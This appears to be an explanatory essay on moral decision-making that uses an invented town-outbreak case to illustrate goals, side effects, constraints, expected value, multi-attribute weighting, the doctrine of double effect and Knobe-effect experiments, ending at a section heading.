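# Evaluating options by their goals, side effects and constraints

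## Options, goals, side effects and constraints

People and institutions commonly compare options by what each would achieve, what else it would cause, and whether it breaks a rule that limits what anyone may do even for a good end. A hospital considering a new operation asks whether it cures the disease, what complications follow, and whether the patient has consented. Moral philosophers disagree about how these considerations fit together. Consequentialists hold, by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition, that whether an act is right depends only on the consequences of that act or of something related to it, such as the motive behind it or a general rule. Deontologists deny this, and many of them point to rules that forbid certain ways of producing good consequences. Much of the dispute concerns how to sort the effects of a choice, so the terms need exact definitions.

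### The terms

An *agent* is whoever makes the decision. The textbook *Making Good Choices* counts clubs, corporations and governments as agents, as well as people, because each can set goals and make decisions as a single unit. An *option* is a course of action open to the agent, including doing nothing. If a tree darkens a householder's kitchen, for example, her options are to cut it down, prune it, buy a brighter lamp or leave everything as it is.

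The *outcome* of an option is everything that happens if the agent takes it. Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, takes a possible outcome to be a total way the world might be if the agent performed the act. If the householder fells the tree, the outcome includes the light, the noise of the saw, the stump and whatever the neighbours do next. An effect is a part of the outcome that would have been different if the agent had not taken the option.

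A *goal* is an effect that the agent is trying to achieve by choosing an option, in this case more light in the kitchen. *Making Good Choices* treats goals as given and leaves the question of whether they are worth pursuing to ethics. It also warns against inferring that a decision is good because it achieves a good goal, which is a version of the claim that the end justifies the means. A *means* is an effect that the agent brings about because it helps to achieve the goal. The householder wants a gap where the tree stood, but only because it will let in light.

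A *side effect* is an effect that is neither the goal nor a means to it. The term refers to harmful effects unless the context indicates otherwise. When the householder fells the tree, the neighbour's terrace loses its shade, and this is a side effect even if she foresaw it. An *incidental benefit* is a good side effect that serves some end other than the goal, such as a winter's supply of firewood. If she had felled the tree partly for the wood, the wood would have been a second goal.

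A *constraint* is a moral rule against a type of act that holds even when breaking it would have better results. If the tree stands on the neighbour's land, the householder may not cut it down without permission, even if she would enjoy the light more than the neighbour enjoys the tree. A constraint can also require a type of act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* give the example of a duty to keep one's promises even if people will keep fewer promises overall as a result.

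Finally, the *baseline* is the situation with which one compares an option's effects. Suppose felling the tree would bring three more hours of light a day than leaving it alone, and pruning it would bring two more. Felling then adds three hours against a baseline of doing nothing, but one hour against a baseline of pruning. Both figures are correct, so a figure for an option's benefit is incomplete without its baseline.

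### A town and an outbreak

The following imaginary case illustrates all of these terms. An outbreak will kill 100 people in a town of 100,000 unless the town council acts. The council can vaccinate the residents with a vaccine that will kill some of them but also protect against a second, unrelated disease. It can seize one immune man and take his plasma against his will to treat the others, killing him in the process. It can also isolate the sick or do nothing. For now, the council knows for certain what each option would lead to.

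| Option | Outbreak deaths prevented | Saved from the second disease | Killed by the option | Cost | Plain sum of lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | 80 | 12 | 5 | $10m | 80 + 12 − 5 = 87 |
| Plasma | 90 | 0 | 1 | $1m | 90 − 1 = 89 |
| Isolation | 76 | 0 | 0 | $4m | 76 |
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0 | 0 |

All the figures use doing nothing as the baseline. No one appears in the table twice. The 12 are not among the 100 whom the outbreak threatens, and the 5 and the immune man would all live if the council did nothing. The same option can look quite different against another baseline. For example, isolation saves 76 lives compared with doing nothing but loses 11 compared with vaccination.

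The council's goal under every option except doing nothing is to prevent deaths from the outbreak. With vaccination, the residents' immunity is a means, the 5 deaths are a side effect and the 12 lives are an incidental benefit. With plasma, taking the man's plasma is clearly a means, but philosophers disagree about whether his death is also a means or only a side effect.

Plasma has the highest plain sum, at 89 lives, compared with 87 for vaccination and 76 for isolation. It would still come first if money were counted, because it is also the cheapest way to fight the outbreak. Most people will still balk at this result, and they might challenge the arithmetic in three places.

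1. Do the 12 count? The council wants to stop an outbreak, and these lives have nothing to do with it. The sum credits them to vaccination at full value.
2. Do the 5 weigh more than lives not saved? The sum treats a resident whom the vaccine kills exactly like a resident whom it fails to protect. Those who think it worse to do harm than to allow it will reject that equation.
3. May the council use the man at all? The sum enters his death as a deduction of one from a large total. If there is a constraint against killing a person for the use of his body, the deduction is beside the point, because the constraint would rule the option out before anyone began to add.

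These questions are independent. A person could count the 12 in full, weigh the 5 like any other deaths, and still refuse to touch the man. According to the doctrine of double effect, intended harm is harder to justify than harm that is only foreseen. This is one possible answer to part of the problem, but any method of combining goals, side effects and constraints needs an answer to all three questions.

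### What makes an option right, and how to choose one

A council member who defends the plain sum might be claiming that an option is right because it saves the most lives, or that the council should decide by estimating the lives saved and adding them up. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, separated these two kinds of claim, calling the first an account of right-making characteristics and the second a decision-making procedure. The first is now usually called a criterion of rightness.

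Act-utilitarianism is roughly the view that an act is right if and only if it contributes at least as much to good states of affairs as any alternative would. Critics had objected that nobody could live by this view, and Bales (1973) sets out their reasons in *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?*, a Polish version of the argument. Someone who stops to compare the benefits of rescuing a drowning man with those of leaving him has, in practice, decided to leave him. A stronger form of the objection is that calculating is itself an act. An agent who can do A or B, and who wonders whether to calculate first, has calculating as a third option, C. Deliberating about A, B and C is then a fourth option, D, and the agent never reaches the end of the series.

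Bales replied that such arguments, even if they are sound, count only against a decision procedure. The right acts may be those with the best results even if estimating results is a hopeless way of finding them. He drew a comparison with physics: a man in a burning building who stopped to calculate whether he would survive a jump would die in the fire, but nobody concludes that Newton's laws are of no help in mastering the world. Bales admitted that he did not know how an agent could find the best act in every case. He thought a true criterion would provide an account of what to look for and a measure of how well any rule of thumb performs.

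The reply answers the objection as the critics stated it, but it does not settle which decision procedure to use. The obvious pairing, as *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* describes it, uses consequences both as the criterion and as the everyday method. Many consequentialists reject this pairing. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, argues that consequentialists should prescribe a decision procedure in which rules dominate.

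In the case of the immune man, a rule of thumb can look just like a constraint. Suppose a health officer never treats anyone without consent, because officials who allow themselves exceptions tend to misjudge them. This rule is her procedure, but her criterion is still the number of lives saved. If seizing the man really would save the most lives, then by her criterion it is right, even though it breaks her rule. Someone who believes in a constraint thinks seizing him would be wrong even then.

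### The facts and the evidence

So far the council has known everything relevant. Agents usually do not, and this makes the word "right" ambiguous in a further way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* introduces this ambiguity with a case that Frank Jackson published in 1991. Jill, a physician, has a patient, John, with a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure John completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

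According to objective consequentialism, Jill ought to prescribe whichever of B and C is in fact the cure. In the standard statement of this view, quoted by Hájek (2024) in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, the right action is the one that has the best consequences. Judged by her evidence, however, Jill ought to prescribe A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two reasons for wanting a standard based on evidence. The first is that we would blame Jill for prescribing B even if she got lucky and John recovered. The second is that she cannot act on the advice to prescribe the drug that is in fact best.

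A person's beliefs can also differ from what her evidence supports. If Jill had become certain, without good grounds, that B was the cure, then B would be right relative to her beliefs but wrong relative to her evidence. Some philosophers think that only one of these standards determines what a person really ought to do, and they disagree about which. Others accept several senses of "ought".

The option that is most likely, on the evidence, to be best in fact is not always the right one to choose. In Jackson's case, drug B has an even chance of being the best choice and drug A has no chance, but the doctor should prescribe A because B might turn out either slightly better than A or enormously worse. A sensible doctor considers how good or bad each possible outcome is, as well as how probable it is.

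### Expected value

The usual way of taking both into account is to calculate an *expected value*: the sum of the values of an option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For an option A with possible outcomes O₁ to Oₙ,

EV(A) = Pr(O₁ | A) × V(O₁) + Pr(O₂ | A) × V(O₂) + … + Pr(Oₙ | A) × V(Oₙ)

where V(O₁) is the value of the first outcome and Pr(O₁ | A) is the probability of that outcome if the agent chooses A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy assigns +100 to a complete cure, +90 to a partial cure and −100 to John's death, and supposes that B and C are equally likely to be the cure. For simplicity it treats the partial cure as certain.

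| Drug | Value if B is the cure | Value if C is the cure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +90 | +90 | 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 90 = 90 |
| B | +100 | −100 | 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0 |
| C | −100 | +100 | 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 100 = 0 |

Drug A has a much higher expected value. With these values, Jill would have to be more than 95 per cent sure that B was the cure before B had the higher expected value. Feldman points out that "expected" is slightly misleading, because the figure need not be one that anybody expects. Drug B has an expected value of 0, but its outcome will be worth either +100 or −100.

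The formula also makes an assumption about risk. Orthodox theory usually works with "utilities", numbers that rank outcomes by the strength of the reasons for choosing them, and an outcome that is twice as good need not have twice the utility. Putting lives saved directly into the formula treats saving 40 lives for certain and having an even chance of saving 80 as equally choiceworthy, but a cautious council might prefer the certain 40.

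Some utilitarians turned to expected value to make their theory easier to apply, but Feldman argues that they made it harder. He breaks the procedure they seem to have in mind into nine steps. The agent lists her alternatives, lists every possible outcome of the first one, assigns each outcome a value and a probability, multiplies them, adds up the products, repeats this for the other alternatives, identifies the highest total and acts on it. A real doctor could not finish the first step, because Feldman found at least 24,000 drugs available for prescription in the United States, and combinations and doses take the number of alternatives well past a million. Finding the act with the best actual results requires knowing the alternatives, their consequences and the values of those consequences. Calculating expected value requires probabilities as well. This is a strong objection to expected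 value as a procedure for agents to follow to the letter, but a weaker one to expected value as a criterion of what is right given the evidence, for the reason that Bales gave about criteria in general.

The council's table also leaves out options that a real council could choose, such as vaccinating half the town and isolating the rest, or paying volunteers for plasma. As long as the outcomes are certain, each option has a single outcome with a probability of 1, so the formula for expected value in lives gives the same number as the sum in the last column.

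## Ranking options by several goals, and how goals differ from limits

The plain sum of lives left out the cost column in the council's table. If the council also wants to save money, it has two goals, and its options may rank differently on each. Suppose it considers only outbreak deaths prevented and cost, ignoring for now the people an option would kill and the 12 whom vaccination would save from the second disease. Vaccination prevents 4 more outbreak deaths than isolation but costs $6m more, so the council has to compare lives with money to choose between them.

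### Scoring, weighting and adding

The standard method in decision analysis is the *additive value model*, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in their textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). The agent scores each option on each goal, multiplies each score by a weight for that goal and adds up the results. For an option x and n goals,

V(x) = w₁v₁(x) + w₂v₂(x) + … + wₙvₙ(x)

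where v₁(x) is the option's score on the first goal and w₁ is the weight of that goal. By convention the worst level on each goal scores 0, the best scores 1, and the weights add up to 1.

*Making Good Choices* gives the example of a student who wants to see a film that her friends have seen, at a cinema she can reach in time. She weights the number of friends who have seen the film at 0.57, the driving time at 0.30 and the distance at 0.13, and scores each film from 1 to 10 on all three. A murder mystery that almost all her friends have seen is showing 20 miles away, by a fast road. Its total is 9 × 0.57 + 10 × 0.30 + 1 × 0.13 = 8.26, compared with 5.03 for a romantic comedy and 2.17 for an action film.

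The textbook bases each weight on how important the consideration is to the student. This can go badly wrong when the options differ little on an important consideration. Driving time may matter a great deal to her, but if all the cinemas were between 20 and 22 minutes away, it should hardly affect her choice. On a scale from 0 to 1, the nearest cinema would still score 1 and the farthest 0. With a weight of 0.30, those two minutes would count for more than half as much as the difference between the film seen by the most friends and the one seen by the fewest.

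*Swing weights* avoid the mistake. The agent imagines an option that is at the worst level on every goal and asks which goal she would most like to move from worst to best. She gives that swing 100 points, scores the other swings relative to it, and divides each score by the total to get the weights.

If vaccination and isolation are the only options, the swings are from 76 to 80 deaths prevented and from $10m to $4m. A council that would pay exactly $6m to prevent 4 more deaths should give both goals a weight of 0.5. If plasma and doing nothing are added, the swings become 0 to 90 deaths prevented and $10m to nothing. The same council, still valuing each life at $1.5m, must now value the first swing at $135m and the second at $10m, so the weight on preventing deaths rises to 0.93. The importance of money relative to lives therefore depends on how much money and how many lives are being compared.

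With only two goals, it is easier to state the price of a life directly. The next table shows the number of deaths prevented times that price, minus the cost, in millions of dollars.

| Option | At $1m a life | At $1.5m a life | At $2m a life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | 80 − 10 = 70 | 120 − 10 = 110 | 160 − 10 = 150 |
| Isolation | 76 − 4 = 72 | 114 − 4 = 110 | 152 − 4 = 148 |
| Plasma | 90 − 1 = 89 | 135 − 1 = 134 | 180 − 1 = 179 |
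| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Isolation ranks above vaccination if a life is worth less than $1.5m, and below it if a life is worth more. Plasma ranks first in every column.

### When adding is valid

Adding up scores assumes that the goals do not interact. *Multiattribute Utility Functions Satisfying Mutual Preferential Independence* explains the usual condition, *mutual preferential independence*, as requiring that trade-offs among any of the attributes (the measures used to score options) do not depend on the levels of the others. Someone who compares jobs by salary, commute length and days a week in the office will probably violate this condition. She might give up $5,000 a year for a shorter commute if she had to travel every day, but not if she travelled once a week, so no fixed weight for the commute fits both cases. She could fix this by scoring hours of travel a year instead of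 commute length.

With only two goals, there is no third goal that could affect the trade-off between them, so the theory requires a stronger condition. The council meets this condition if it would pay the same amount to save each additional life, however many lives it has already saved and however much it has already spent.

Together with some technical conditions, independence ensures that a sum of scores can rank the options correctly, but not that it shows how much better one option is than another. A council that rates one swing at half the value of another is making a claim about how much better, so it must also assume that the strength of its preference for a change on one goal stays the same whatever the levels of the others. According to *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022), some published applications cite independence alone and never mention strength of preference,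 and several popular textbooks, including Keeney and Raiffa's, do not discuss the issue.

### Priority rules and satisficing

A council that refuses to put a price on a life can still rank its options. Under *lexical priority*, it compares the deaths prevented and considers cost only to break ties. Vaccination then ranks above isolation, and would even if it prevented only one more death and cost $1bn more. Few councils could follow this rule consistently, because there is nearly always another death to prevent somewhere, so they would never reach their second goal.

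*Strength And Order In Practical Reasoning* (2002) describes a stricter ordering, in which a higher reason removes a lower one from consideration. Antigone, in the Greek tragedy, believes that the law forbids her to bury her brother and that religion requires it. She also believes that the decrees of the gods override the laws of kings, so she does not need to weigh the two duties. The paper's everyday example is a man who wants to fly to Paris to see an art dealer but has promised to spend the weekend with his family. His promise is a reason to disregard his wish to buy a painting. But the paper allows that he might break or renegotiate the promise if the paintings were cheap enough, and he would then be weighing the promise against the wish.

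The economist Herbert Simon proposed choosing without a complete ranking. An agent *satisfices*, in his term, if she sets a good-enough level for each goal and accepts an option that reaches every level. According to *Goal Programming*, a chapter on a mathematical technique that builds on this idea, Simon reasoned that people in complex organisations have incomplete information, limited resources and conflicting interests, so they aim for satisfactory targets instead of trying to maximise anything. A doctor choosing among Feldman's 24,000 drugs would do well to satisfice too.

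The result depends on the targets and on the order of the search. If the council will accept any option that prevents at least 75 deaths for at most $5m, isolation and plasma both pass, and it takes whichever it examines first. If it raises the minimum to 78 deaths, isolation fails. Satisficing is most plausible as a rule for when to stop looking. It is harder to defend when the agent already knows of a better option and could take it without further sacrifice.

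### Goods without a common measure

Some philosophers object that certain goods cannot be measured against each other. *Strength And Order In Practical Reasoning* quotes Joseph Raz, who asks why practical reasoning should be "dominated by one value" when friendship, loyalty and justice matter in their own right. The paper also quotes Aaron Sloman, who points out that a rule can rank saving life above every other goal without a common measure. Goods that lack a common unit may therefore still be comparable.

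Some cases are harder because no ranking seems right. Suppose a student is choosing between a career in law and a career in music, and neither seems better. If the two were exactly equally good, an extra $100 a year for the lawyer would make law the better choice, but it does not. Many people conclude that the two careers are *incomparable*.

Ruth Chang replied in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls this fourth relation parity, or being *on a par*. One of her arguments compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and they are not exactly equal either, because a slight improvement in one would not make him the more creative of the two. But a hopeless sculptor is clearly less creative than Mozart, so Mozart is comparable with at least some sculptors. Chang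 then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly more creative than the last, from the hopeless one up to Michelangelo. If no small improvement can turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable, and the only relation left for them is parity.

The weak point is the premise about small improvements, which resembles the claim that losing one hair never makes a man bald. John Broome prefers to explain such cases by vagueness. On his account, "more creative than" may have no sharp boundary, and then it is indeterminate which of the two is more creative.

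If vaccination and isolation are on a par, the council has no exact price for a life. It may choose either, and making isolation $10,000 cheaper would not change this. But a series of such choices can leave the council worse off. It could switch from isolation at $4m to vaccination, and later from vaccination to isolation at $4.1m. Each switch looks permissible, yet the council ends up paying $100,000 more for the isolation it started with.

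### Simon on goals and limits

Suppose the town now sets a budget of $5m, which is enough for isolation but not vaccination. The council's goal had been to save as much money as possible, but that goal has become a limit that each option either stays within or exceeds. Eilon's *Goals and Constraints in Decision-making* lists this kind of conversion among the standard ways of handling several goals. Firms may treat profit in the same way. According to the theory that TheorizeIt's *Administrative behavior, theory of* attributes to Simon, a firm must earn a certain minimum profit, and once it has, it gives priority to other goals.

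Simon drew a general conclusion in *On the Concept of Organizational Goal* (1964). He used "constraint" for any limit on a choice, moral or not, and argued that goals and limits are formally alike. An acceptable course of action has to meet a whole set of requirements, and it is often arbitrary to pick out one of them as the goal. A person planning meals can look for the cheapest diet with enough nutrients or for the most nutritious diet within a certain sum. The council can likewise replace "prevent as many deaths as possible" with a minimum, which gives it two requirements on the outcome:

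deaths prevented ≥ 76
cost ≤ $5m

Nobody could tell from these two lines which one explains why the council is acting.

Mohr (1973), in *The Concept of Organizational Goal*, reviewed attempts by Simon and others to do without the concept of a goal and found them unconvincing in important respects. The two lines omit the fact that an agent with a goal normally wants more of it, whereas the council gives no credit for a 77th death prevented if it requires only 76. A goal also guides the search for options. The council met because of the outbreak, and nobody would start by listing ways to spend less than $5m and then check whether any of them saved lives. Simon recognised in his article that some requirements guide the search while others test the options it finds. In a later paper, he distinguished goals from limits by defining rational behaviour as behaviour suited to achieving given goals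 within given limits.

### The price of a limit

Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) describes constraints as givens that are not themselves objects of rational calculation. But one can calculate how changing a limit would affect the result. NEOS Guide's *The Diet Problem* does this for the cheapest diet that meets certain nutritional requirements and contains no more than a set number of servings of each food. The solution includes 10 servings of milk and 10 of bread, the most that the limits permit, and 1.94 of corn. Each limit has a *dual value*, which is roughly the change in total cost if the limit rises by one serving. It is −0.073 for milk and −0.113 for bread, so allowing one more serving of milk would lower the total cost by about 7 cents. The dual value for corn is 0 because the amount in the diet is well below the limit.

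The council can put a price on its budget limit in the same way. Suppose, for simplicity, that it could combine isolation and vaccination in any proportion, and that the number of deaths prevented rose at a constant rate with cost. Every $1m spent beyond the cost of isolation would then prevent two thirds of a death. A council that could find more money but sticks to $5m is therefore acting as if preventing one more death were worth no more than $1.5m.

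A limit and a price that lead to the same choice today may lead to different choices when the facts change. If vaccination prevented 90 deaths instead of 80, it would prevent 14 more than isolation, at a cost of about $430,000 each. A council that valued a life at $1m would pay for this, but a fixed budget of $5m would still rule vaccination out. Budgets are simple to apply and help keep officials in check, but this council would have good reason to ask for a larger one.

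### Why a moral constraint is not like a budget

None of these methods favors vaccination or isolation over plasma, which prevents more deaths than either and costs less. Plasma beats both whatever the weights and whichever goal has priority, and it meets every target that they meet. Only doing nothing is cheaper, and it beats plasma on the weighted sum only if a life is valued at less than about $11,000. Anyone who thinks the council may not seize the immune man therefore needs a reason other than deaths prevented or money.

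In Simon's notation this looks easy, since the council could add a third line:

people killed for the use of their bodies = 0

The council could even work out what would be lost by following the rule against killing the man. With a budget of $5m, it would have to choose isolation over plasma, which saves 14 fewer lives and costs $3m more. If keeping to a budget led to such losses, the council should ask whether the budget was worth keeping. The town has a budget because it wants the money for other things, and if those things matter less than the lives, it should spend the money on saving the lives. The rule against killing the man doesn't save anything for a better use, so someone who accepts it can know exactly what would be lost and still think the council must follow it, at least until the losses become extreme.

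The third line also fails to capture what many people mean by a constraint. Suppose that by killing the immune man the council could stop a neighbouring town from killing five people in the same way. If the aim were to minimise such killings, the council should go ahead, but a constraint would still forbid it. The council could repair the line by writing "people killed *by the council*", because an outcome includes who did what. But the reason for adding those words is a moral view about what the council may do, which does not come from the notation.

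Simon's account of administration allows for the distinction. Simonsen's *Administrative Behavior*, a summary of Simon's book of that name, reports that decisions rest on factual premises and value premises, and that the value premises include both goals and moral and legal constraints. Simon's example is a park foreman choosing between cutting grass, planting and mending roads. His values are standards of appearance, cleanliness and recreational use, while his budget, work methods and unit costs are facts. The budget determines what the foreman is able to do, whereas a moral constraint applies to things an agent is able to do, such as the council's seizing the man. The council could also vote itself a larger budget, but it has no power to waive the man's claim against being killed, which only he could waive, if anyone can.

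## Telling intended effects from side effects

An *intended* effect is either the agent's goal or a means to it, and every other effect is a side effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the usual example of two wartime pilots. A terror bomber kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve, while a tactical bomber attacks a military target, foreseeing that his bombs will kill civilians nearby. Both may be equally certain of killing the same number of people, so the difference between them must lie in their plans.

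### Bratman's three marks

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman treats intentions as parts of plans that an agent fills in over time. On this view, an agent who intends an effect reasons about how to bring it about, rules out other plans that conflict with it, and adjusts what she is doing if it fails to occur. She need not do any of these things for an effect she merely expects.

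Bratman applied the marks to the two bombers. The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* traces this pair of cases to earlier work by Elizabeth Anscombe and Jonathan Bennett. In Bratman's version, the terror bomber intends to bomb a school and kill the children inside. The tactical bomber, whom Bratman calls Strategic Bomber, intends to bomb a munitions plant next to the school and knows the explosion will kill the same children.

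The terror bomber has to work out how to kill the children, for instance by finding out when the school is full, while the tactical bomber only has to work out how to destroy the plant. Suppose each then considers a troop movement that would be useful in itself but would lead the enemy to evacuate the school. The terror bomber must reject it because it would wreck his plan, but the tactical bomber can order it. If the children move to another building as the planes approach, the terror bomber will change course and the tactical bomber will fly on to the plant.

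These differences concern what the agent would do in circumstances that may never arise, so an observer may have little evidence of them. A council's intentions are even harder to judge, because its members can vote for the same option with different plans. But the town's case is fairly clear. If the vaccine turned out to be harmless, the council would be delighted and would not look for another way to kill five residents. If the immune man ran away, the council would chase him, because it needs his plasma. But if he unexpectedly survived the procedure, it would have no reason to kill him. By Bratman's marks, the council intends to take the man's plasma but does not seem to intend his death.

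### The removal test

Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, offer a test that needs only the agent's goal and a description of what causes what. Their subject is automated planning, in which a computer program searches for a series of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. Each action changes certain facts. Stated in words, their definition says that a fact M is a means to a goal E if and only if

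1. E is true at the end of the plan, and
2. there is some set of actions in the plan such that, if M were no longer an effect of those actions, E would not be true at the end.

To apply the test, one deletes M and runs through the plan again, skipping any action that has become impossible. Suppose a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever that diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. If one deletes the man's death, the trolley still takes the side track and the five survive, so his death is a side effect.

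In another version of the paper, Lindner and colleagues reject a simpler definition by Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, on which roughly any effect that one action requires is a means to whatever a later action achieves. In their counterexample, a robot announces tea, which makes Bob and Alice want some, and then serves Bob and then Alice. The robot can serve Bob only if he wants tea, and it serves Alice later, so the simpler definition counts Bob's wish as a means to Alice getting tea. But Alice still gets her tea if Bob's wish is deleted, so his wish isn't a means to it.

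The next table applies the removal test to the town. The goal in each row is to prevent outbreak deaths. Vaccination would prevent 80 and plasma would prevent 90.

| Option | Effect removed | Is the goal still reached? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | The residents' immunity | No | Means |
| Vaccination | The 5 deaths from the vaccine | Yes | Side effect |
| Vaccination | The 12 lives saved from the second disease | Yes | Side effect (an incidental benefit) |
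| Plasma | The council's having the plasma | No | Means |
| Plasma | The man's death, as a separate fact | Yes | Side effect |
| Plasma | "The man is drained and dead", as a single fact | No | Means |

The test gives the common-sense answer about vaccination. For the immune man, it gives opposite answers depending on whether we describe losing his plasma and dying as two facts or one.

### Where the test misleads

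The words "some set of actions" are needed because an effect can occur more than once in a plan. If an agent lights a room with both a lamp and a candle so that she can see an object, she can still see it after the light from one of them is deleted, so the test has to delete the light from both. But always deleting every occurrence would fail for a switch that reverses the state of a light with each press. If she presses it twice, deleting the effects of both presses leaves the light in the same final state, while deleting only one changes it. Lindner and colleagues therefore consider every combination, which makes the test laborious for long plans. They prove that verifying that a plan uses no harm as a means is co-NP-complete, which implies that no known method is fast in every case.

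Considering every combination also produces false positives. Suppose the light starts on and the goal is for it to be on at the end. Pressing the switch twice achieves nothing, but deleting one press would leave the light off, so pressing the switch counts as a means to having the light on.

Lindner and colleagues themselves give an odder example. An action produces a neutral fact and a harm. A later event then brings about the goal if both are present or if neither is, and it causes the harm in any case. If the agent did nothing, the goal and the harm would both still come about. If she acts, however, deleting the harm from her action's effects leaves only the neutral fact, so the later event no longer brings about the goal. By the test, she has used the harm as a means, although her action made no difference to either outcome.

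A more ordinary difficulty is that an effect can help an agent without her knowledge. Suppose vaccination prevents 80 outbreak deaths only because news of the 5 vaccine deaths frightens people into staying at home. By the removal test, the 5 deaths are then a means. But the council did not bring them about because they would help, so they are not a means in the usual sense. The test shows which effects the goal depended on, but we still have to ask which of them the agent was relying on.

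### The problem of closeness

Lindner and colleagues also consider a version of the trolley case in which the only way to save the five is to push a big man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. They describe the result of the push as a single fact, "dead on track". Deleting that fact puts the man back on the bridge and the trolley kills the five, so his death counts as a means to saving them. But his body, not his death, stops the trolley. If lying on the track and being dead were separate facts, one could delete his death and the five would still survive.

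Philosophers call this the *problem of closeness*. A harm can be so close to what the agent needs that it seems absurd to call it a side effect, even though the harm does nothing for the goal. The council needs the immune man's plasma, but his death doesn't add to the supply. Jonathan Bennett showed in *Morality and Consequences* (1981) that the same is true of the terror bomber. The enemy will surrender because people believe the civilians are dead, so the bomber needs them only to seem dead until the war is over. His plan would still work if they got up unhurt afterward. By this reasoning, their deaths are a side effect, like those the tactical bomber causes.

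One response is to accept this result and say that an agent intends only what her plan strictly needs. This makes the distinction sharp, but it implies that hardly any killer intends his victim's death. A man who poisons his uncle for an inheritance strictly needs only a death certificate that the lawyer believes, so on this view he doesn't intend his uncle's death. Anyone who draws the distinction in order to condemn the terror bomber will want a wider account of what the bomber intends.

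In the 1967 article that introduced the trolley problem, Philippa Foot discussed a wider account, on which an agent intends anything very close to what she is aiming at. In one of Foot's examples, a fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, trapping a party of explorers behind him as the water rises, and they have a stick of dynamite. If they used it, it would be ridiculous for them to say that they intended only to blow him to pieces and not to kill him. But Foot saw that this account requires a criterion of closeness, which is hard to find.

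Certainty doesn't show that an effect is intended. If an agent intended every effect she was certain her means would have, the tactical bomber would intend the civilians' deaths too, because he is as sure of them as the terror bomber is.

It seems more promising to count a harm as intended when causing it is the same act as carrying out the means. Blowing a man to pieces is killing him, so the explorers would intend his death. But the tactical bomber would then intend the civilians' deaths too, because his one act of dropping bombs both destroys the plant and kills them. Another test would count a harm as intended only if the means were impossible without it. This would cover the explorers but not the terror bomber or the council, because civilians can seem dead without being dead, and a man could survive losing his plasma if someone replaced it quickly enough.

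Bratman's marks suggest that what an agent intends depends on the plan he actually has. A commuter who plans to drive to work intends to drive, even if he could get there another way. Likewise, a terror bomber who can't fake deaths, and so works out how to kill people, intends to kill them, even if something else would have served his purpose. This is a good answer to Bennett's case as long as the bomber thinks of his task as killing. But a bomber who thought only about making civilians look dead might choose the same target and the same bombs, and it would be strange if his choice of words made the difference. The answer also doesn't cover the immune man, because the council's doctors have to work out how to extract plasma, but not how to kill.

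The same problem arises in medicine. Some Catholic moralists have held that a doctor who performs an abortion to save a pregnant woman's life intends the death of the fetus, but that a doctor who removes her cancerous womb only foresees it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that critics find it hard to see why the death isn't a side effect in both cases or intended in both, and that no clear solution has emerged. Warren Quinn proposed avoiding the problem by asking whether the agent deliberately involves the victim in her plan, instead of whether she intends the harm.

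### The chairman and the environment

Most of these arguments appeal to what it would be natural or ridiculous to say about a case. An experiment by Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, cast doubt on whether ordinary judgments of this kind are a reliable guide. He randomly gave each of 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories. In one, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care about harming the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme and the environment suffers. The other story is the same except that the programme helps the environment.

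In both stories, the chairman foresees the effect on the environment and is indifferent to it. But 82 per cent of people who read the first story said he harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23 per cent of those who read the second said he helped it intentionally. Knobe found a similar difference when he asked 42 people about a lieutenant who sends a squad up a hill, caring only about capturing it. When the order moved the soldiers into the line of fire, 77 per cent said he put them there intentionally, but when it moved them out of the line of fire, only 30 per cent said he did so intentionally.

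Knobe also asked how much blame or praise the agent deserved, on a scale from 0 to 6. The average was 4.8 for blame and 1.4 for praise, and people who assigned more of either were more likely to call the effect intentional. He suggested that this difference might explain the difference in judgments about intention.

The result has held up well in large studies. Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) retested the chairman case in *Many Labs 2*, which repeated 28 published findings, each on about half of 125 samples from 36 countries and territories. The effect was 1.75 standard deviations, compared with 1.45 in Knobe's own data, according to FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in a register of replications.

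Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, tested the two stories on a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany. Of those who read about the harm, 90.5 per cent called it intentional, compared with 7.5 per cent of those who read about the help. The gap was about 20 percentage points smaller among first-generation immigrants than among people without a migration background, and about 11 points larger among managers than among other people.

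Outside these populations, the evidence is more mixed. Robbins, Shepard and Rochat (2017), in *Variations in judgments of intentional action and moral evaluation across eight cultures*, used a similar story about an agricultural policy. Most groups at least tended in the usual direction, but villagers in Samoa were more likely to call the good effect intentional than the bad one, and villagers in Vanuatu leaned the same way. The leader in their story was a high chief instead of a chief executive, and follow-up experiments suggest that his status may explain the reversal. Rasouli Manesh, in *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, found no significant difference between Iranian participants' judgments of harm and help in any of several stories.

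### Do people call a harm intended because they condemn it?
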